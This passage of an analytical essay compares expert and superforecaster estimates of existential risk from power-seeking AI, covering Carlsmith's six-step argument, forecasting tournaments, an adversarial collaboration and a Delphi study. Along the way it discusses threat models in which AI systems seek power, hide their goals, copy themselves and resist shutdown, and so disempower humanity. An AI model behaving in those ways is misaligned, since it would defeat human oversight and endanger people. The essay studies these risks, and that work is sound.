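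Soares's total is almost four million times Thorstad's, but that factor mostly reflects how low Thorstad's estimate is, so it is a poor measure of the group's disagreement. Without Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer, the totals range from 0.4% to over 77%, a factor of about 190, which is still enormous for people who had read the same report and answered the same questions. The seven people in the middle lie between 0.5% and 12%, a factor of 24.

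### Where the gap comes from

The form lets readers trace a disagreement between two people to particular steps. Thorstad and Kokotajlo are the clearest example. Their answers multiply to about 0.00002% and 44%, which differ by a factor of about two million. On a logarithmic scale, each step accounts for a definite share of that gap.

| Step | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Ratio | Share of the gap in logarithms |
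|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 77% | 1.03 | under 1% |
| Incentives | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% | 75% | 750 | 46% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 90% | 3 | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 95% | 190 | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 | 0% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for 82% of the gap between Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's totals, measured on a log scale. If Thorstad adopted Kokotajlo's answers on those two steps and kept his own on the other four, his total would be about 3%, and the gap would shrink from a factor of two million to a factor of about 14. The two men agree almost exactly about when powerful AI will arrive and how bad losing control would be, which can't be seen from their totals alone.

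Other pairs are less clear-cut. Lifland's product is 74 times Garfinkel's, and he gave the higher number on all six steps. They differ most on alignment difficulty, by a factor of five, and next most on disempowerment, by a factor of 2.7. If they agreed on both of those steps, their products would still differ by a factor of 5.6. This looks more like the general difference in outlook that critics of common methods have in mind, although alignment difficulty stands out.

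Comparing the variance of the total with the variances of its inputs gives a rough idea of how common that pattern is. This comparison leaves out Thorstad, the second anonymous reviewer and Soares, and counts Wallace's missing answer as 100%. Among the remaining ten people, differences on the separate steps account for about 63% of the variance in the logarithm of the product. The other 37% arises because people who went high on one step tended to go high on others. That corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.14 between answers to different steps. Ten hand-picked people can't settle the matter, but these ten don't seem to have each expressed a single level of worry in all six answers.

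Equal totals can also conceal a disagreement. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at a total of 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that the relevant systems would be feasible by 2070, and a 95% chance that they would do great damage if they were built and proved hard to align. The anonymous reviewer put those chances at 90% and 10%. If both learned that such systems had become feasible and kept their other estimates the same, Wallace's total would rise to about 17%, while the anonymous reviewer's would rise only to 2.5%.

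### Two things the form did not settle

Several reviewers disagreed about warning shots, which are early, limited accidents that frighten people into acting. The first anonymous reviewer expected them to prevent the worst failures. Kokotajlo thought that a lot of the optimism about AI depended on them and saw many ways the world might never get a suitable one. The form has no separate step for warning shots, and Nanda wanted one.

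Soares and Carlsmith argued about the same question at more length. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thought an AI system that could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage could probably also kill everyone, so the world probably wouldn't get a warning on that scale. He also doubted that anyone would heed one. He wrote that the coronavirus pandemic was a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and that he didn't expect governments even to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction after the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and threats of war against countries that defied the bans.

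A person's view of how governments react to accidents affects steps four and five together. This question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change someone's estimate of the larger risk, but the six inputs record it only indirectly. So the form can show that two people disagree about disempowerment without showing that they disagree about how governments react.

The meaning of the fifth step was also unclear. Garfinkel's review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, praised the report as clearer than almost everything else on the subject, but he wasn't sure which futures would count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith accepted that this was an edge case and replied that the answer depended on whether the copies counted as human and on how far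 people had intended the change. Garfinkel said this vagueness was one reason he found it hard to give a probability at all. Some of the spread on steps five and six may therefore come from people picturing different events. A shared method should be able to remove that kind of disagreement, but this one had not fully done so.

### How Thorstad defends his lowest number

Alignment difficulty was Thorstad's lowest input and contributed the most to his gap with Kokotajlo. In his review, he had asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will all tend to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. He goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), arguing that alignment difficulty and high-impact failures both rest on this idea, and that its defenders have not established a version strong enough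 to support them.

Thorstad first argues that an agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve many of its goals. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that pursues power may also want only a moderate amount. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks that takes much more than ordinary misalignment. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

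Supporters of the argument often cite cases in which training gave an AI system the wrong goal. One system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that these examples come from very simple systems, and that a language model understands instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

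That test is weak evidence because it shows that the model could identify what people would object to, but not what a far more capable system would do with real power at stake. Thorstad himself lists as a reason for concern that a misaligned system might hide its goals.

There is also a gap between his argument and his number. His conclusion is that the leading arguments do not establish that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. A reader who accepts every word of it goes back to whatever probability they would have given without those arguments, and for one person that might be 0.1% and for another 20%. The form identified the disputed input, and Thorstad then spent a paper on it, which is roughly what supporters of common methods hope for. But the paper takes the reader back to a prior. (It also restates the six premises without making each conditional on the last, so anyone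 who put numbers on that version could not simply multiply them.)

### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have a panel of superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Twenty-one of them answered the six questions separately in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone had a last chance to update their answers in May 2023.

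| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of the 21, September 2022 | Final median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

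By the end, the panel's probabilities for the first three steps multiplied to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three steps, the panel's multiplied to 0.5% and his to 25%. The superforecasters thought it quite likely that people would have both the means and the motive to build AI systems that were hard to align, but very unlikely that humans would lose control as a result. In this comparison, splitting the estimate into steps made it clear that the disagreement was mainly about what happens after the systems are in use.

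In the bottom two rows, the product of the medians fell by a factor of four between the two rounds, while the median total tripled. This may be partly because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median total. Suppose three people answer two questions. The first answers 80% and 10%, the second 10% and 80%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median answer to each question is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median total is 8%. In a real panel either figure can be larger, and which one was larger changed between September and May.

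Some forecasters also gave totals that did not follow from their own steps. Most of the 21 seem to have multiplied, but one gave a total of 15% with answers that multiply to 0.4%, and another gave 5% with answers that multiply to 0.007%. Both had given low figures for the last step, 10% and 6%. They may have read it as a question about catastrophe overall, when it asked whether a disempowerment that had already happened would be catastrophic. A group comparing totals would have to check them against the steps, because people who agree on a rule for combining the steps may not all apply it.

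The first-round spread was no smaller than the reviewers'. Totals ranged from 0.000002% to 15%, a factor of more than seven million, excluding one forecaster whose total was zero and another who answered "20% or around 0%".

The panel also estimated directly how likely humanity was to go extinct, or have its potential drastically curtailed, through loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming AGI existed by 2070. The median was 6%, which looks inconsistent with 1%, or with 0.2%. Most of the difference could come from the wording. The 6% is conditional on AGI existing by 2070, which the panel thought only 40% likely, so the unconditional figure is nearer 2.4%. The direct question also allows 130 more years for things to go wrong, and it doesn't require a trillion dollars of damage first, a system with Carlsmith's three properties, or the other steps in his argument.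 But the forecasters may also have been more worried when they considered the outcome as a whole than when they considered it in pieces. The two questions differed in too many ways to separate these explanations.

Carlsmith said the results had moved him somewhat, but not heavily. The written arguments in the reviews hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to bare numbers from people whose proven record was on shorter-term questions. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worried less than he did, and he regarded the last step as largely a matter of ethics, on which a forecasting record counts for less. But he accepted that if higher numbers from the panel would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried. A large gap remained after the panel had read his case in detail and he had read theirs, as it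 did between the sceptical and worried forecasters who debated extinction risk for longer.

### Does the six-step form push the answer down?

Soares and Kokotajlo objected to the structure as well as the numbers. They suspected Carlsmith of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, which is breaking a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and getting a low total that depends more on the number of steps than on the evidence. Soares argued that if people who want to seem reasonable answer about 50% at each of *n* steps, the total will be about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two.

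One reason for the bias is that people find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true. If four surprising things have already happened in the predicted order, whoever predicted them was probably right about something important, so the fifth should be much more likely than it seems now. Soares's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. If Trump was a better campaigner than Silver assumed, his success at one stage was evidence that he would succeed at the next.

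Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and tried a version with three steps, which came to 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. If the number of steps had been lowering his answer, the shorter version should have given a higher one. He conceded that this was a limited check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also recast the argument as a case for humanity being fine and got about 95%. Soares was not persuaded, because in the recast version any one of the steps is enough for survival. Someone who answers 50% at every step then gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, so the two versions share the same bias.

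Soares wanted an argument in which survival needs several things to go right. Humanity might need, for example, at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that the result depends on whether survival needs all three. People might solve an easy problem in less than twenty years, or with a mediocre research culture.

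His more general reply was that some claims do have many parts. The chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you is tiny, and splitting it up is the right way to see that. Analysts have to find a claim's actual divisions and, where a hidden factor links several steps, make that factor its own step. This seems right in principle, though it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever writes the form. Carlsmith thought that "AI arrives", "alignment is hard" and "we fail" were about the fewest steps this argument could have.

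Lifland objected that a reviewer going through Carlsmith's steps is likely to imagine one developer and one system, and to forget how many developers there may be. To take invented numbers, if twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. He argued that one should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that takes over, much as good players of a strategy board game think about which positions would put them in reach of winning. Carlsmith agreed that such a state mattered, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too much else, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

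In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a forum discussion of the report, one critic said the world looked to him like one heading for this catastrophe, and asked what evidence could have raised Carlsmith's estimate much above 5% if it was. Carlsmith answered that agreement on a higher figure could have done so, either among a large, established body of experts with models as good as those of climate science or among people with a record of predicting such events decades ahead. He added that a sound method can still miss a true claim. If someone has been wrong 99 times out of 100, you should doubt their next prediction, even if it turns out to be right. The two differed here in their priors about dramatic predictions, not over the six steps. Another participant defended the steps as a standard correction for forecasters' tendency to overestimate the chance that something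 will happen.

Three reviewers' answers give some evidence of the size of the bias. Garfinkel's multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent, and he thought the number of steps might have pulled him down. Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, but he stated 65%, partly to correct for the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares got 69% with six steps and 77% with three. The correction would multiply Garfinkel's estimate by perhaps five. The two pessimists had much less room to go up, so the effect is clearer in their chances of avoiding this catastrophe, which fell from 56% to 35% for Kokotajlo and from 31% to 23% for Soares. These corrections are substantial but leave a wide gap. Soares's 77% is about 190 times Garfinkel's total, and would still be about 38 times as high if that total were raised to 2%. The remaining gap comes from their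 different inputs. Carlsmith had predicted in the forum discussion that people who rejected his conclusion would mostly turn out to reject his inputs, and on these figures he was largely right.

Like the pruned fault trees, a form can also push everyone's answer down by leaving out routes to the same outcome, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about chains of conditional probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a structure with two paths. In both, transformative AI arrives and takes over. The outcome is then fatal either if the AI is misaligned or if it is aligned but people can't correct it:

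p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every input is 50%, this gives about 19%, while Carlsmith's six steps give 1.6%. The two estimates are for slightly different events, but a person who answered 50% to every question would look like a pessimist on the first form and close to a sceptic on Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith doubted that routes outside his premises made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up half, everyone's total should double, and the spread would stay the same.

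In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his own estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the six steps. He had told Soares that he was thinking of raising the fifth, because he thought a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage was more likely to be on its way to losing control altogether. The note doesn't show how much of the increase came from that step.

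## Forecasters who debated AI extinction risk for months

Carlsmith's reviewers followed the same steps but debated little with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran two projects with nearly the reverse arrangement. Participants got common questions, definitions and rules of discussion, and plenty of time to argue, but they could reach their estimates however they liked. These projects test whether people converge once they mean the same event and have heard the same arguments, which is only part of what a common method would give them.

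### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Participants forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts, which gave participants a reason to try to change each other's minds.

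Months of debate mostly failed to narrow the forecasters' disagreement about extinction risk. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed roughly 800 million people, the specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about the near future, though specialists expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

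Some people doubted that the debate had been serious. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote afterwards that his team posted fewer comments and chat messages as the months went by. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people disagreed. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a couple of months was too little time for newcomers to absorb the arguments about AI while also debating a dozen other questions.

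### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second project, designed partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

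Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

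| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Gap between the medians, in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Ratio of the medians | 250 | 167 |
| Ratio of the groups' means | 53 | 52 |
| Ratio of the highest forecast to the lowest | 650 million | 550,000 |

How much they converged depends on which row of the table you look at. The gap between the medians fell by a fifth in percentage points and by a third as a ratio. But the ratio of the means hardly changed, because the sceptics' mean fell too, from 0.54% to 0.46%. The huge drop in the last row comes almost entirely from the lowest forecast, which rose from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%, a difference too small to matter for policy.

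Even this modest convergence owed a lot to the news. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and governments were starting to react. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, three of them citing how policymakers or the public had responded to AI. Only one cited something like a historical argument, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one changed a forecast only to correct a typing error. No comparison group followed the news without debating, so we can't tell how much the debate itself contributed.

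The starting gap was also partly due to the organisers recruiting people from the two ends of the range. The medians differed by a factor of 250, compared with a factor of eight between the tournament's groups. We can't infer from these 22 people how far apart forecasters in general are. They are better evidence on whether a large disagreement survives a long and fairly friendly argument, though people with settled views may be harder to move than most.

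Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap: poor engagement, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the longer term, and a deeper difference in worldview.

### Had they understood each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and that people would probably manage to control AI. The concerned group described the sceptics' case in almost the same terms. The sceptics also correctly reported the concerned group's view that alignment was a hard technical problem, progress was fast, and competition would make developers careless.

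Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. That seems fair, but the evidence is only moderate, because they judged for themselves how well the lists matched and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary also noticed that the sceptics left out an argument when they summarised the concerned group's case. The argument, which came first on the concerned group's own list, was that *survival* requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same argument to Carlsmith. Each side thought the outcome it considered unlikely was the one that required many things to happen. They disagreed about structure, and without a shared model they had no obvious way to settle it.

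### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. They picked 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and gave four a more careful treatment. For each question, forecasters estimated the probability of a yes and the catastrophe risk if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated each forecaster's implied risk if the answer was no, using those two numbers and the forecaster's current estimate of the risk.

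They then calculated two scores. The first, value of information, measures how far one person expects the answer to move their own estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, thinks a yes has a 35% chance, and would move to 28% after a yes and 15.7% after a no. The score weights the size of each move by its probability:

value of information = 0.35 × D(28%, 20%) + 0.65 × D(15.7%, 20%)

Here D(q, p) is a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

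D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With base-ten logarithms the total is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217 for this person, so the crux scores about 2% of the maximum. Even so, it would have been among the better questions for the concerned group.

The second score, value of discrimination, measures how much two people should expect an answer to reduce the gap between them. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The two people in the next table, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, had the median score among the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

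| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

They would disagree more after a yes and less after a no. The scoring method combines their two probabilities of a yes into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the gap after each answer by that answer's combined probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, because their score measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

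### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

Part of the reason is that people who follow Bayes' rule can't expect new evidence to move their estimates in a particular direction. Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, average 22.9%, which is Yael's current estimate, and the same holds for Blake. If they agreed on the chance of a yes, and Yael's estimate stayed above Blake's, their expected gap in percentage points would equal their present one. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, so the pooled probability gives more weight than Yael does to the result that would lower Yael's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to remove much of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

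A low estimate also limits how much a forecaster can expect to change it. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later holding an estimate of 1% or higher, because that chance alone would put the present estimate above 0.1%.

The actual answer could still matter. If METR reported those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The ratio between them would fall from 250 to 25, though the gap in percentage points would hardly change. The score is low partly because the median sceptic gave this result only a 1% chance. Results also varied widely between pairs. The question would be expected to close 23% of the gap between one sceptic and one concerned participant, but to widen the gap for a few other pairs.

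The other cruxes show how little the two groups had in common. Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were five named alignment researchers. If at least three of those researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic said these researchers hadn't persuaded him so far, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds. Learning the answer to the question about these researchers would be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

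Participants also disagreed about which way some evidence pointed. Ten of the 22 said that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was close. The concerned group was similarly split over the METR question, because a test that catches a dangerous ability also shows that the testing works. A common method could make everyone use the same growth figures, but they would also need to agree on the likelihood ratio.

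Common wording also did not guarantee that forecasters had the same event in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, on the question of whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine one that fights off governments, while a sceptic may imagine something that barely meets the definition.

The researchers conclude that their 33 questions about the years up to 2030 leave most of the disagreement unexplained. This is probably right for each question separately. But they didn't ask what forecasters would believe if several of the surprising events happened together, so the questions might explain a good deal more in combination.

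### A thousand years and a broader set of outcomes

The groups were much closer on some longer-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The median sceptic expected it in 2450, and three sceptics answered "never".

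Sceptics gave several reasons for this delay of centuries. They expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought machines might take much longer to master physical work than mental work, and that societies might decide not to use the most powerful systems. The sceptics' median probability of such a decision by 2100 was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

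At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.25 |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

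(The medians for the separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

People whose estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than a hundred nearly agree about a broader set of outcomes over a thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues credit both the longer horizon and the broader outcomes, and their figures allow a rough division between the two. At the end of the project, the ratio between the estimates for 2100 was 167. Broadening the outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces it to 4.6, and extending the deadline then reduces it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the broader outcomes account for about three-quarters of the narrowing. In percentage points, however, broadening the outcomes increases the gap from 20 to 27 points, and the longer horizon then cuts it to 10.

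The medians show the same pattern on whether AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, at 32% and 1%. That ratio is far smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, so some of that larger gap came from disagreement over whether a few people would survive in remote places. That can't be the whole explanation, because the medians still differ by a factor of 32 on a question that a few survivors wouldn't affect.

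The near-agreement is also less useful than it looks, because the two groups spread similar totals differently across outcomes and dates. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100 and a lot of it on extinction. Its median for AI deliberately wiping out humanity by then was 12%, against 0.02% for the sceptics. For a large fall in well-being caused by human misuse of AI, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 4% against 2%. A government deciding what to do in the next ten years would get very different advice from the two groups.

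### How far to trust a theoretical argument

The remaining explanation is that the two groups also disagreed about how to read history. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within decades very unlikely. The concerned group more often started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both are reasonable readings of history, but they lead to very different priors.

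Sceptics also generally doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps were much use for forecasting, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and thought base rates were a poor guide to unprecedented events. This would explain why the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 2% if experts it had chosen accepted a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, while the sceptics' median would not change.

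Readers of the online summary argued about whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody knew whether the concerned group trusted long arguments in general or only this one, and that trusting only this one could be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side by default. A third accepted that but thought it was no excuse, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good predictions.

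That last argument has some force, but Carlsmith's doubt about superforecasters also applies, since their record comes from questions that mostly took less than two years to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute lists two studies that would help, one testing whether the same people differ in the same way on other subjects and one testing whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse.

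This matters for a shared method because a risk model like Carlsmith's is itself a theoretical argument with several steps. The concerned group might accept its result as a reasonable estimate, but the sceptics could assign a probability to every step and still disregard the result, because they doubt that anyone can learn much about the distant future this way.

### A Delphi study with 272 experts

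*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study that involved more people but less argument. It asked 272 specialists to assess 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw how others had answered and read their anonymous reasons.

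On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continued. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That is at least sixty times the tournament's estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The two sets of numbers may not conflict, though, because they describe very different events. A catastrophe in the tournament meant about 800 million deaths, while here a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or a comparable disaster for democracy or privacy was enough.

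The common scale didn't ensure that the experts pictured the same event either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that one expert may have been thinking of deaths and another of money, and that harms at the same level may not be equally bad, since a permanent global dictatorship is arguably much worse than a million deaths. They also asked about a world with "pragmatic" safety measures but described them only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

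The main article doesn't compare the spread of the harm estimates between rounds, so it can't show whether the rounds brought the experts closer together. Such a comparison would need care, because only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds, and the later questionnaires were pre-filled with people's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

The final disagreement was large. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave similar middling estimates of expected harm but differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. The published 95% interval for the 21.5% figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only uncertainty about the group's average. With about 120 experts on that risk, an interval of that width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements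 that the Delphi method could not, but the 2023 project gives little reason to expect that it would.

### Whose estimates move

Other people's estimates can change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, whose overall probability for Carlsmith's argument had been among the highest, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

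| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject. The fall among the self-described experts came from only two people, so it means very little, but the other eight didn't move, which fits with what happened in 2023.

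The event also created a disagreement. Beforehand, people's estimates had no clear relation to how much they knew. Afterwards, those who had started out knowing less gave higher estimates than those who had known more, though everyone had heard the same discussion.

This is weak evidence about debate in general. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was already about 50%. One of the two people who analysed the survey had also given the talk, and some respondents may have felt that he hoped for higher estimates. Someone who leaves such an event more worried may also lower their estimate after hearing a good sceptic the following week. If newcomers are this easy to sway, a panel with many of them could converge on the views in whatever its organisers gave it to read.

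## Whether new evidence has moved the estimates since 2022

The forecasters of 2022 and 2023 changed their estimates very little after arguing with each other, but they were mostly arguing about things nobody had seen yet. Since then AI has improved enormously, the dates for some of their forecasts have passed, and researchers have run experiments on inputs that used to be guesses. If observation can settle disputes about inputs, it should have settled some of them by now.

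### The tournament's first results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
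|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same improvement in language models. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent gives about 65 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress, so the fair figure is considerably lower.

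Over all the resolved questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate specialists $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the specialists by more. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

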